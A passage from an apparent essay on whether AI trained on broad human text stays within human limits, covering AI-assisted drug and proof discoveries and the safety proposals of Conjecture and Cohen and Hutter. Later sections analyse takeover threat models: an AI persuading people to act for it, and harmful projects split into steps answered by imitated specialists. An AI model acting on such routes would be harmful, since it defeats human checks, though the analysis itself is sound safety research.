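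Two other tests did lead to new laboratory work. Co-scientist suggested existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and specialists reviewed the suggestions and chose which to try. Several inhibited leukaemia cells. Some already had evidence behind them, but Gottweis and colleagues knew of no earlier evidence for a compound called KIRA6. Many compounds that kill cells in a dish fail as treatments.

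The system also suggested ways to treat liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue, and some of the drugs reduced signs of scarring in lab-grown liver tissue. Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics told New Scientist that these drugs were already well known to counter fibrosis. If so, this success is more like the rediscovery of Vosgerau's article than the discovery of the fish-oil connection.

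### Robin and an eye disease

FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, announced a system called Robin in May 2025. Robin combines programs that search and summarise the literature with one that analyses experimental data. FutureHouse used it to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss.

Robin drew on the literature to suggest helping the cells that support the retina swallow debris from the light-sensitive cells above them. It proposed an experiment to measure this and a list of drugs to try, and people did the laboratory work. Y-27632, a compound that blocks the ROCK enzymes, made the cells swallow more. Robin then proposed measuring how the compound changed the cells' gene activity, and its analysis singled out ABCA1, a gene that helps cells remove fats. After another round of suggestions and tests, the strongest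 candidate was ripasudil, a ROCK blocker that doctors in Japan already prescribed for glaucoma.

FutureHouse says Robin produced the hypotheses, experimental plans, data analyses and figures in the main text of its report. People built the system, chose the disease and handled the cells. The experiments did not involve patients, so they suggest that ripasudil affects a process that may matter in the disease, but they don't show that it preserves sight.

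FutureHouse also says that nobody had previously proposed ripasudil for the dry form of macular degeneration. The claim is narrow because researchers who study the disease already knew about ROCK. A 2015 article in *Cell Reports* had linked the enzymes to immune cells involved in macular degeneration, and laboratories had used Y-27632 to help retinal support cells grow. The new part was the combination of the drug, the form of the disease and the way of treating it.

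Swanson found both links in print, while Robin took from the literature the idea that clearing debris might help the retina and relied on new experiments to find out which drugs increased the clearing. Those experiments ruled out plausible candidates that did not work, which reading alone could not have done. They also make it harder to say how much of the result came from combining what specialists had written.

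Neither system isolates the effect of imitation, because both use models that were trained further after learning to predict text, and both can look up articles while they work. Published successes are also poor evidence of how often such systems fail. Patel discussed this selection bias in reported AI discoveries with the mathematician Terence Tao. To estimate a success rate, researchers would need to record every hypothesis a system proposed and test a random sample as carefully as the ones that looked best.

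In another interview, with the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson, Patel again discussed whether AI can find hidden connections between fields. They also discussed the new proofs AI was discovering in mathematics. A computer can check a finished proof, but testing the fish-oil hypothesis required a trial, which came two years later.

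## Mathematical proofs that draw on distant fields

In 2026 AI systems produced many proofs of well-known conjectures, and mathematicians have described where the ideas in a few of them came from. The clearest case is a proof that applied tools from one branch of mathematics to a famous problem in another, the kind of connection Patel had found missing in 2023.

### Points exactly one unit apart

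In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. His best arrangement was a square grid. If the points have whole-number coordinates, each point well inside the grid has 16 others at a distance of √65, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes that distance 1.

Multiplying 65 by the prime 17 doubles the number of neighbours, and multiplying by 29 doubles it again. But the grid has to be wider than the distance, so multiplying by a prime also multiplies the number of points by about that prime. The primes that work (5, 13, 17, 29, 37 and so on) keep getting larger, so each doubling requires a larger increase in the number of points than the last.

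Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, which would mean that the average number of neighbours grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture by finding ever larger sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) unit distances, for some fixed ε above zero. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shortened proof in which ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Will Sawin, who co-wrote the paper, later raised ε to 0.014, according to the Mathematical Association of America.

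The construction comes from algebraic number theory, which studies number systems larger than the whole numbers. We can treat each point of Erdős's grid as a number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. The model replaced this system with a sequence of increasingly complicated ones. In these, a single ordinary prime splits into more and more factors, each of which can double the number of neighbours, so the same prime can produce more neighbours.

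Suppose, for simplicity, that each step doubles the number of neighbours and multiplies the number of points by 1,000. After f steps there are 2^f neighbours and 1,000^f points, so the number of neighbours is roughly the number of points to the power 0.1, however large f becomes. The conjecture ruled out growth at a fixed power like this. In most such sequences, other quantities grow fast enough to cancel the gain. Number theorists have known since the 1960s how to build sequences, called infinite class field towers, in which those quantities grow too slowly to cancel it.

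Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* notes that this use of existing tools was new. Bloom and three other mathematicians used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).

### Who could have found it

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, lists four things a mathematician would have needed to find the counterexample. Only one of them, knowing enough about class field towers to finish, is a matter of breadth. The mathematician also had to spend a long time on the problem, try seriously to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, and think it worthwhile to extend the grid to other number systems.

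At least one person came close to meeting all four. Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist, had briefly looked for a counterexample using other number systems. He thought of making the systems more and more complicated, but found the idea "very scary" because such attempts often fail. Sawin explains that an expert might give up early because the natural approach is to choose one number system and enlarge the grid within it, which gives Erdős's original bound whichever system one chooses. That result gives no reason to try a sequence of systems.

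Melanie Matchett Wood believes that if someone had assembled the nine mathematicians to look for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying the AI's. If Wood is right, the result was within reach of a team of human specialists, but nobody had a reason to form the team. However, Wood made this estimate after seeing the answer, and Tsimerman warns in the same paper that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished.

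Daniel Litt concludes that if the problem stayed open because the people working on it didn't know the relevant number theory, then the incentives that keep mathematicians in separate fields have made them miss good results. This is Jones's burden of knowledge within a single discipline. A model trained on text from both fields doesn't depend on geometers and number theorists talking to each other.

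### Two proofs with closer sources

On 31 July 2026 OpenAI circulated an AI's solution to the long-standing problem of whether every group is "sofic". A group is a collection of reversible operations that can follow one another, such as the rotations of a cube. It is sofic if shuffles of a large finite set can imitate any finite part of it with very few errors. The AI found a group that is not sofic.

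Thom (2026), in *On the existence of non-sofic groups*, says that a crucial step in the proof relied on Gábor Kun's work on expander decompositions, which split a network into well-connected pieces, and on centralizer rigidity, a theory Kun and Thom developed together. Thom had always hoped the theory would have major applications, but "had not found the right setting". One of the theory's inventors could therefore have known both the theory and the problem. The AI's advantage was seeing how to use the theory, so this proof is weaker evidence for the value of breadth than the unit distance result.

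The ideas behind a proof can be hard to trace, as with the Riemann hypothesis, which was proved in November 2026 without an accompanying paper to explain how the ideas fit together. The hypothesis sets a tight limit on how far the number of primes can stray from a simple estimate. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Levent Alpöge worked with Anthropic's models and released 17.4 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge began with an easier version of the problem, then steered the search towards a setting that might let him combine two ideas. He says that Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. The proof did combine ideas, but a person chose the direction of the search.

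### A code nobody had seen before

The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns a colouring puzzle. Each item gets one of a fixed set of colours, and each rule links two items so that the colour of one determines the colour of the other. If all the rules can hold at once, the puzzle is easy, because we can colour one item, follow the rules to the rest, and start again with another colour if two rules clash. The conjecture states that the puzzle becomes extremely hard if we know only that nearly all the rules can hold. Even distinguishing such a puzzle from one where at most 1% of the rules can hold would be as hard as a huge class of problems that computer scientists believe have no fast solution.

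OpenAI released an AI proof on 6 October 2026, with a Lean version. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, read it that night with the help of AI. She describes "a completely new bizarre code with a noise test" in messages quoted in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). A code here is a redundant way of writing a solution that lets a checker catch errors by reading only a few symbols. Moshkovitz says the proof uses neither the long code nor the short code, the two that experts would expect. She still thinks a proof using a more natural code might exist.

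Finding a new code seems to take more than joining two published facts. Abreu and colleagues excluded this kind of result from their framework because it needs a method that none of the experts has used. But new constructions also have parts, and Moshkovitz calls this one recursive, meaning that it builds on copies of itself. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, jokes that AI, unlike most mathematicians, is "merely combining known ideas". It is hard to say how unfamiliar an arrangement of known parts has to be before it stops counting as recombination.

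Human specialists in this field also invent codes for the same purpose. Dor Minzer of MIT had studied related questions for seven years, and a few months before OpenAI's release he and two graduate students proved a weaker related result, the 4-to-1 Games Conjecture. Their proof also used a new error-correcting code, according to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026). The AI went further than these specialists, but nothing Moshkovitz describes suggests that it did so by drawing on a distant field.

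### Breadth, depth and length of search

In a spring 2026 interview with Patel, quoted in *Some Notes on AI*, Terence Tao said of AI systems, "They excel at breadth, and humans excel at depth." He thought the systems could not build on partial progress. A climber who can't reach the top can stop at a handhold, help others up and try again from there, but an AI that failed had to start over. According to Hvylya, Tao wanted mathematicians to set out broad classes of problems instead of one or two deep ones, so that AI could make the easy observations and experts could work on the hard problems that remained. He hoped that science would eventually have both breadth and depth.

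The proofs that followed make it harder to claim that only humans have depth. Tao (2026) reports in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that he and 24 other Fields Medal winners wrote in September that AI could now solve major outstanding problems in many fields. The ten results OpenAI had announced in August already covered groups, convex shapes, lattices, networks and quantum games. This range shows breadth, since few mathematicians could contribute to more than one or two of those subjects.

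By October Tao was describing the limits differently, calling AI's abilities "extremely jagged" in *Math 2.0* (Tao, 2026). The systems can often solve problems whose answers can be checked objectively, and the person prompting them increasingly needs no special expertise. They do much worse on tasks that depend on taste, contact with the physical world or scarce data. Tao adds that most problems at the frontier of mathematics remain unsolved even after massive spending on computation.

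Timothy Gowers offers a way to make "depth" more precise in the unit distance paper. He measures a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let experts reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits and the reconstruction takes time t, the difficulty is roughly:

2ᵏ + t

The first term is there because an expert without the hints could try all 2ᵏ possibilities. Gowers guesses that the counterexample needed fairly short hints. One is "look for a counterexample". Another, supplied by Sawin, is to try a sequence of increasingly complicated number systems. Gowers suspects that an earlier human proof about distances between points needed much longer hints, because it used several surprising ideas.

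On this measure, breadth and search both reduce the hints needed, but in separate ways. Someone who knows about class field towers needs only a short hint to use them. A system that can try 1,000 times as many ideas needs about ten fewer bits of hint, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A proof that seems to show breadth might therefore owe just as much to the number of ideas the system could try.

### What imitation, reward and checking each supply

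None of these proofs shows what imitation alone can do, because developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning after imitation training, and the models can then work on a problem at length. The difference between imitation alone and imitation followed by reinforcement learning matters both for judging breadth and for the safety proposals that assume a limit on imitators.

The model most plausibly acquired the knowledge through imitation. Its written reasoning on the unit distance problem includes the remark "Number fields deserve a closer look". Victor Wang thinks the model probably drew on papers by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna about class field towers. Wood complains that the AI's paper failed to cite closely related work of this kind.

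Training that rewards correct answers can teach a model persistence and a sense of which lines of work are likely to succeed. Published papers leave out most failed attempts, so a model that only imitates them sees few examples of recovering from a dead end. Reward favours whatever habits lead to correct answers, including backtracking. Arul Shankar noticed that the model spent most of its reasoning trying to build a counterexample, went through many ideas quickly, and worked methodically once it had the right one. Bloom credits such results to "superhuman levels of patience" combined with wide technical knowledge, and MAA stresses the model's willingness to assume Erdős was wrong and keep going.

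Imitating human authors may even limit what a model can do. Quanta Magazine reports that Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, who tried GPT-5.2 on many Erdős problems, found that it made little progress if they told it a problem was unsolved, so they learned to prompt it as though the problem were easier. The warning hurt its performance possibly because human authors who call a problem open rarely go on to give its solution. As in the planets example from Cunningham's essay, a model may know more than it reveals when the prompt calls for an ordinary author.

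Checking makes rare successes usable, although it adds no mathematical ideas. If a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, 500 independent attempts have a 99.3% chance of including a valid proof. Without a reliable check, someone would have to find that proof among hundreds of wrong ones. Price used a simple version of checking, passing each solution to a fresh copy of the chatbot for criticism and repeating the process.

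Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a computer checks every step of a formal proof in Lean, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Gasarch points out that someone may still translate the theorem into Lean incorrectly and so verify a different statement. Proofs that a computer hasn't checked this way are more prone to error. According to Huxiu, OpenAI released 722 documents in October and the next day withdrew three and patched 14 because of sign errors.

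The unit distance proof appears to have depended less on this kind of filtering than some others. Alon and colleagues say the model generated the mathematics in one shot, and human experts then verified it. But "one shot" describes only the successful run, and earlier runs may have failed. The newsletter Natural 20 says OpenAI did not disclose the prompts, the number of attempts or the computing cost.

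Failures are also easier to miss than successes. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi reports that OpenAI's Noam Brown said after the August results that the company had tried other major problems without success. Google DeepMind gave a more useful count of attempts in May, when its best agent solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or about 2.5%, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. An earlier DeepMind-led effort examined 700 problems, solved four, and found solutions to nine more that had been published and forgotten, much like Vosgerau's neglected article on migraine.

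### Giving the base model more attempts

Researchers have tried to separate imitation from reward by comparing a base model with the same model after reinforcement learning. A single attempt favours the rewarded model, so they also allow each model many attempts and count a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, its chance of solving it within k independent attempts, called pass@k, is:

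1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The average over all the problems estimates how much a model can solve at all, rather than how reliably. A made-up example with two problems shows how the ranking can reverse.

| Model | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | Average, one attempt | Average, 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 1% | 3% | Nearly 100% |
| After reinforcement learning | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

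Training with reward has made this model ten times as good on the first attempt, but the model no longer finds a solution that the base model occasionally found.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports this pattern in real models. Standard reinforcement learning often improved first-attempt accuracy without extending the range of problems that the model could solve in many attempts, and sometimes narrowed that range. Base models produced correct outputs within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is well within a normal computing budget, though the researchers concede that random typing would also succeed given an astronomical number of attempts. To guard against lucky final answers, they checked some mathematical reasoning by hand and used programming tasks, where automatic tests check whether the code works.

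On this reading, imitation had already supplied the solutions and reward mostly made them more frequent. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that this limit comes from the standard method. When every attempt at a problem fails, all the attempts earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the problems that most need a new approach. A planned curriculum can provide the missing training signal, and the paper reports that it enables a model to solve problems beyond the base model's range. Both results could be right, since they concern different ways of using reward.

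Neither settles the matter for research mathematics. Suppose a proof needs 100 steps and a base model gets each one right 90% of the time. It would complete the proof about once in 38,000 attempts. If training with reward raised the figure to 99% per step, the model would succeed more than a third of the time. At 50% per step, the base model would need about 10³⁰ attempts, far more than any laboratory could run. For long proofs, making a model more likely to produce steps it can already produce can have the same practical effect as giving it a new ability.

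The comparison also does not test the effect of breadth, because the base model and the rewarded model were trained on the same text. It can show how much reward adds to a broad model, but not how much worse a narrow model would have done.

### How to isolate breadth

An experiment on breadth would have to vary the models' training text and hold everything else constant. Researchers could train two networks of the same size on equal amounts of text. The narrow network's text would consist of combinatorics, discrete geometry and general prose. The broad network's text would replace part of that mathematics with algebraic number theory and other branches. Luo, Sun and Love made a similar proposal for neuroscience.

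Because the broad and narrow models get the same total amount of training, the broad one trains on less geometry. Researchers could train a third model for longer, on all of the narrow model's geometry plus the other branches. If it beat the broad model on geometry, the margin would show how much the broad model had lost by dividing its training among branches.

All three would then attempt the same problems, some needing one field and some needing two, with the same number of attempts and the same checker. Suppose the narrow and broad models each solved 40% of the single-field problems, but the narrow model solved 10% of the two-field problems and the broad model solved 30%. That 20-point gap would be good evidence that breadth helped with synthesis. A lead of the same size on both kinds of problem would suggest that the broad model was better overall.

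The researchers should run the test before and after giving both models identical reinforcement learning. A gap already present in the base models would come from imitation, helped by repeated attempts and checking. If the gap appeared only afterwards, the broad model would have needed reinforcement learning to make use of the extra text it was trained on. The reinforcement learning must use only geometry problems, because other problems could teach the narrow model the number theory it is supposed to lack. The researchers could also let a narrow geometry model exchange messages with a narrow number theory model, to see whether one broad model does better than the pair.

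This would be hard to do in practice. Number theory turns up in textbooks on cryptography and in articles about famous problems, so a filter would miss some of it. The training text would also have to exclude solutions written by reward-trained models, because a model that imitated them would indirectly pick up the effects of reward. Training many large models from scratch is expensive, so researchers would probably have to use small models and exercises with known answers. An exercise that needs two fields may be much easier than Erdős's problem.

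## Safety proposals that rely on a human ceiling

Some proposals for safe AI depend on the system being no more capable than a person, and imitation seems like a natural way to enforce that limit. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) explicitly assumes that even a perfect imitator can only do as well as its source. The paper treats this as a drawback because it predicts that other kinds of AI will eventually outcompete imitators. For someone worried about losing control of AI, the limit is the main reason to favor imitation.

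Whether imitating humans keeps a model within human limits depends largely on whom it imitates. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) objects that developers train models on nearly all written text rather than one person's writing, so an imitator could plan with "a breadth of knowledge not accessible to any single human". It could also work faster than a person, use software tools and run as many copies at once.

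*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes using a model to predict what people would write, including people who do not exist yet, with a different expected limit on its output: what any conceivable human could do. Whether someone with every profession's knowledge counts as a conceivable human is unclear. No one lives long enough to learn it all, though a person could learn any one part.

### Swapping a person for a system

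In 2023 the AI company Conjecture proposed "Cognitive Emulation", a plan to build systems that reason the way people do and stay within a human-like range of ability. Such a system would be good at chess for the same reasons that people are. Conjecture wanted to copy the logic of human thought, not the physical brain, and to minimize the parts of the system that nobody understands. It aimed to make the system's limits predictable, but did not claim that the system's values would be good.

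The proposal relies on society's long experience with people. Laws and institutions rest on the assumption that nobody can do more than a human can, and Conjecture argued that they would fail against a system that broke this assumption. It therefore proposed testing whether these systems could replace the humans in any scheme without breaking it or drastically changing how it behaves. Conjecture called this a good way to tell a real cognitive emulation from a slightly fancier version of the AI it was trying to avoid.

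Suppose a company wants to build a chemical plant beside a river. A chemist designs the process, a hydrologist models the effects of a spill, a lawyer applies for the permit, and an accountant approves the spending. If a system with an ordinary accountant's knowledge replaces the accountant, very little changes. Now suppose the replacement is no better at accounting but also knows everything the other three know. It still approves invoices correctly, so it passes a test that covers only the accountant's job.

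The project as a whole may change a great deal. The new accountant might improve it by noticing that the spill model leaves out a tributary. But a manager who dislikes the hydrologist's conclusions could now ask the accountant for a different spill model and a matching permit application. This scheme used to require four people to cooperate, and now it requires much less cooperation, even though no single skill has risen above the human level.

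Conjecture's proposal therefore needs a limit on the whole combination of abilities. A rule that the system may never beat the relevant specialist would not be enough, because the 85% model in the three-field test satisfied that rule and still outscored every person overall. The individual ceiling is much closer to what the proposal requires because it would exclude that model.

One commenter on Conjecture's proposal disputed that people know how to keep even human-level systems safe, pointing to corporations whose leaders race one another to build AI. Conjecture had already conceded part of this in its footnotes, which say that humans are familiar rather than inherently aligned, and that a malicious or negligent user could still do great harm.

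Others asked what would stop someone from removing the limits. Connor Leahy, Conjecture's founder, said in an interview that making such a system superhuman would probably be as easy as changing some variables, and that it would then no longer be safe. He mentioned doing science and running a company as possible uses. Both usually take several kinds of expertise, so the most valuable uses would give people a reason to loosen the limit that the swap test requires.

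The programme later moved towards narrower systems. Conjecture's web page *Cognitive Emulation* describes training language models for specific, predictable tasks and building software from them, rather than tuning one model for maximum generality. *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) set out the company's plans for 2025 and beyond. Leahy led the company until 2026 and is now US director of the nonprofit ControlAI. Conjecture withheld most technical details when it announced the idea, and it does not seem to have published a swap test on a working system.

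### No human has ever taken over the world

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that an advanced system trained to imitate people would very likely not seize total control of humanity and then cause or allow human extinction. Their argument relies more on human behaviour than on human ability. No human has ever gained such control, and very few would accept extinction if they did. A system that did both would be easy to tell apart from a person, which an advanced imitator should not be.

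Most of the paper answers six arguments for the opposite conclusion. In several, a goal-seeking process forms inside the imitator and takes control of it. According to one, accurate prediction requires choosing what to think about, and the process making those choices pursues accuracy as a goal and discovers that controlling the world would help. Cohen and Hutter reply that the process has only ever seen its choices affect the computation it is part of. A model of that computation explains everything the process has experienced and is simpler than a model in which its choices also affect the outside world, so the process has no reason to adopt the second model.

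In another of the six, the process behaves well during training and waits for a chance to act. Cohen and Hutter answer that during training it only approves the work of the part that imitates people. A fixed "yes" would work equally well, so training would tend to gradually remove the process. They admit that this reply depends on the network's design, and they trust it less than their other replies. Neither reply depends on how many people wrote the training text.

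Cohen and Hutter make an argument that relies on a human ceiling. Suppose someone prompts a model with the opening of a story in which a superintelligence conquers the world, and the model continues the story by acting it out. Cohen and Hutter point out that the model is imitating the story's author, who doesn't know how to conquer the world and can describe the conquest only in outline. They say a human-written story won't contain a working plan because "humans are not able to generate such plans".

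That is a claim about what people know, and it is plainly true of one novelist. For a model trained on millions of authors, the reply works only if the team ceiling is low enough that nobody could assemble a working plan even from everything those authors know between them. Cohen and Hutter give no argument for this, because they do not discuss a model that pools many people's knowledge. History offers some support, since governments have had large staffs of specialists who could confer, and none has gained control of all humanity.

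### Does the argument survive many demonstrators?

The main argument puts a limit on what an imitator does, but not on what it knows. A model could have every specialist's knowledge and still be indistinguishable from a nurse when imitating one. The question is whether the limit on behaviour still holds when the model has many people to imitate.

In the simplest case, it does. Suppose the model picks one author at the start and imitates that author faithfully to the end. If gᵢ is the chance of picking author i, and Pᵢ(E) is the chance that author i would bring about some event E, then the model's chance is:

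P(E) = Σᵢ gᵢPᵢ(E) ≤ maxᵢ Pᵢ(E)

A weighted average can't exceed its largest term, so the model is no more likely to cause a disaster than the most dangerous author is. The same reasoning showed that an averaging model can't outperform its best expert. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) formally analyzes a learner designed mainly to ensure that events the demonstrator would rarely cause remain unlikely.

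The human ceiling can fail if the model switches which author it imitates partway through. For example, a dangerous project might have five steps, each in a different field. If each specialist has a 90% chance of completing the step in their own field and a 1% chance of completing each of the others, the chance that one specialist completes all five is 0.9 × 0.01⁴, or about one in 110 million. A model that imitates the right specialist at each step has a 0.9⁵, or 59%, chance of completing the project, even though each step is something a person could do.

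A faithful predictor would not normally switch specialists within one document. If it wrote the first step as a chemist, it would also write the second as a chemist and get it wrong. But if each step is asked as a separate question, the predictor answers each one as the relevant specialist. In the fictional world of simulated experts, writing out the middle step had the same effect on a small scale.

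When a model imitates many people, the willingness to cause harm and the ability to cause it can also come from different people. Commenting on Grilo (2024), a forum post about Cohen and Hutter's paper, Geoffrey Miller objected that some of the people a model might imitate want a large part of humanity dead. Grilo replied that such people won't train the most powerful models, and that leading models imitate people in general, very few of whom would cause extinction. His reply answers the worry about extremists who build their own models, but not the worry about a model that learned from everyone, including extremists. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that a prompt can lead a model to imitate a very specific kind of person, who need not be benevolent.

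A faithful imitation of an extremist would have only the extremist's knowledge. But the imitated extremist could ask five imitated specialists for one step each, and they could answer without seeing any sign of the overall purpose. This would combine the extremist's willingness with the specialists' ability. Current models may or may not do this unprompted, but a person could certainly do it with them by playing the extremist and asking the five questions.

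Cohen and Hutter could fairly call that misuse by a human, which their argument was not meant to rule out. With many demonstrators, the argument still gives some reason to think that a pure imitator would not try to take over, but much less reason to think that nobody could use one to accomplish something extraordinary.

### Unwilling or unable

Matthew Barnett accepted the paper's conclusion but not its reasoning. In the same forum discussion, he argued that no human has taken over the world because no human has been able to, which reveals little about what people would do if they could. He thinks imitators are probably safe because they will be weak, but he doesn't think weakness is a reliable guarantee of safety in the long run.

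Grilo defended the paper by arguing that people's wants level off. He said that someone who receives $10 million would rather put it in an index fund than gamble on reaching $10 trillion, that most people who gain power do so gradually, and that a good imitator would behave the same way. Barnett replied that many people would take $10 trillion without others' consent if they could, and that he would be surprised if fewer than one in ten would.

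Grilo attributes the safety of an imitator to human motives, and Barnett attributes it to human weakness. Neither discusses breadth, but it bears directly on their disagreement, because knowing more fields makes an imitator more capable without changing its ambition. If Grilo is right, breadth alone does little to reduce safety, but if Barnett is right, every field the model learns reduces it. Nobody can test this by observing people, because nobody with ordinary motives has ever had that much knowledge.

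Cohen and Hutter conclude that regulators could safely treat imitators more lightly than systems that plan over the long term to maximise a reward. Few leading models would qualify for this lighter treatment today, since reinforcement learning gives them abilities that don't come from imitation. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) argues that keeping a model close to an imitator while training it with reward is an unreliable restraint on advanced systems.

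### Predicting people and following their steps

Conjecture's plan and the argument about imitators both depend on the assumption that a system trained on human text will think or act like a human. Yudkowsky (2023) disputes this in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, arguing that predicting a text can take far more intelligence than writing it.

His clearest example is a web page that lists the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. Writing the page is easy, because the author can choose 83 and 89 and multiply them to get 7,387. Predicting it requires working out 83 and 89 from 7,387, which no person could do with large enough primes. More ordinary text is also harder to predict than to write. The results section of a scientific paper reports outcomes that the scientists may not have foreseen. Human mistakes are harder to predict than to make, and an author may spend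 hours on a verse that the model has to predict at once.

Yudkowsky concludes that training keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level. If he is right, none of the three ceilings holds in the limit of perfect prediction. To predict results sections perfectly, a model would have to predict the outcomes of experiments that baffled every scientist involved, even if they conferred.

Replying to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Paul Christiano agreed about the limit but thought another question mattered more before models reach it. He asked whether a model's most useful thinking is the work it does to predict a person's words, or the reasoning in the words it predicts. He suggested testing this by having a model forecast a news story in two ways, first by predicting the outcome directly and then by predicting a human reasoning about it step by step. If the second works better, the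 model is benefiting from steps it copied from people, which lead to right answers for the same reasons they do when people follow them.

Christiano thought the direct method had an advantage because models pick up knowledge about news stories that no human has, but he expected copied reasoning to be more useful for most economically valuable work. He also expected AI to transform the economy well before models came near the limit Yudkowsky describes.

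Another comment illustrates the gap between a task's difficulty and a learner's ability with a game of rock paper scissors in which one player sees the other's move in advance, but encrypted. Winning every round requires breaking the encryption, which may be harder than proving a famous theorem. A program that wins a third of the rounds is doing no better than chance. Similarly, text prediction can be extraordinarily hard even if a particular model is only moderately good at it.

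Evidence from earlier cases supports both sides. The models took their lead on BrainBench using Christiano's direct method, without any written reasoning. But writing out the middle step helped a great deal on two-hop questions, which suggests that copied steps account for much of the models' success when a question needs several facts.

Whether a model's useful reasoning happens in written steps or in direct prediction matters for safety, because people can read written steps. If the reasoning is in the steps, an overseer can check each one with help from the relevant specialist. Even then, the model isn't held to the individual ceiling, because the steps may come from different professions and a single overseer may be unable to follow them all. If the reasoning happens in direct prediction, there may be no steps to read.

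One reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* called the abilities of a pure text predictor an academic question by 2024, because developers were already adding synthetic data and other kinds of training. These newer methods make it harder for safety proposals to rely on a human ceiling.

### When nobody else needs to agree

Large projects have always needed many specialists, and each of them can obstruct a project that is harmful. An engineer can refuse to sign a drawing, a toxicologist can warn a regulator, and a bookkeeper can ask what a payment was for. Many laws depend on this protection, though few mention it.

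Suppose a harmful project needs 20 specialists, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing or reporting it. The chance that none of them does is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If a broad model replaces 18 of them and does what it is told, that chance rises to 0.9², or 81%. Real people often stay silent because their colleagues do, so needing 20 people probably gave less protection than the 12% figure suggests, but a project that needs only two loses most of that protection.

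*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes the same check from the point of view of an AI that wants to take over. Until robots are as dexterous and common as people, such a system would have to persuade humans to act for it, and each attempt could expose part of its plan. Breadth reduces the number of people it would have to approach for advice, but it would still need people to carry out the plan.

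The people who carry out a model's instructions may be the ones least able to object. A laboratory technician can follow a list of steps without knowing what they will produce. In the past, the person who wrote the list would have understood it and might have refused to write it. A developer can train a model to refuse as well, and a broad model might even detect a dangerous combination that no narrow specialist would notice. But copies of one model share the same training, so if one copy doesn't refuse, the others probably won't either, whereas 20 people would each decide separately.

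### A university already knows this much

A good reply to all this is that society already lives with organisations that know far more than any person does. A university has specialists in nearly every subject, and a large company can hire whomever it needs. Society controls these organisations with contracts, audits, courts and taxes. If a broad model is like a company, perhaps the law needs only modest changes.

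The comparison is right about knowledge. It also shows that breadth alone does not make a system powerful, since most universities have broad knowledge and are not dangerous. Epoch AI found in its tests that models still do worse than the staff of an ordinary organisation at some kinds of work.

The comparison with human organizations is less reassuring about control. A company's breadth is spread among people who can quit, leak documents or go on strike, whereas a model provides the knowledge without needing their cooperation. A university's expertise also serves mainly those who run it, pay for it or study there, while a model offers a similar range to anyone with an account, including someone who could never persuade 20 specialists to help.

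Companies also have difficulty combining what their employees know, because people explain things to one another slowly, in speech and writing, and much gets lost. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* predicts that copies of an AI will exchange information much faster. If so, a model might reach the team ceiling with far less time and effort than a team needs, and a company would then be the wrong comparison.

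The commenter who objected to Conjecture's plan would also say that corporations are a poor model of safety. The comparison should reassure people who think society controls large companies well, but anyone who thinks it controls them badly should conclude that a company without dissenting employees would be worse.

### One demonstrator

If breadth weakens these proposals, a developer could try to build systems without it. The most extreme version imitates a single person, which is the case where Cunningham's learner could only match its demonstrator.

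The obstacle to training a model on only one person's writing is the amount of text. Someone who wrote 1,000 words every day for 50 years would produce about 18 million words. The full articles used to train the neuroscience-only models come to more than 600 million words, assuming 5,000 words each. That is over 30 times as much, and the smallest of those models only matched the average neuroscientist. A developer could instead tune a general model to imitate one person, but the tuning would change the model's style much more than the knowledge it had already gained from other people's writing.

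Even a perfect imitation of one person could outdo that person. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* notes that imitators can reach superhuman performance by acting faster and smoothing out inconsistencies. A thousand copies could also work on different parts of a problem at once, though they would all have the same knowledge and blind spots.

### One field per model

Another option is to train each model in a single specialty. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes building a broad system that answers questions but pursues no goals, then using it to write training text for narrow models. A narrow model might be superhuman at designing batteries but have no knowledge of hacking or persuasion. The paper argues that such a model could not escape human control by itself.

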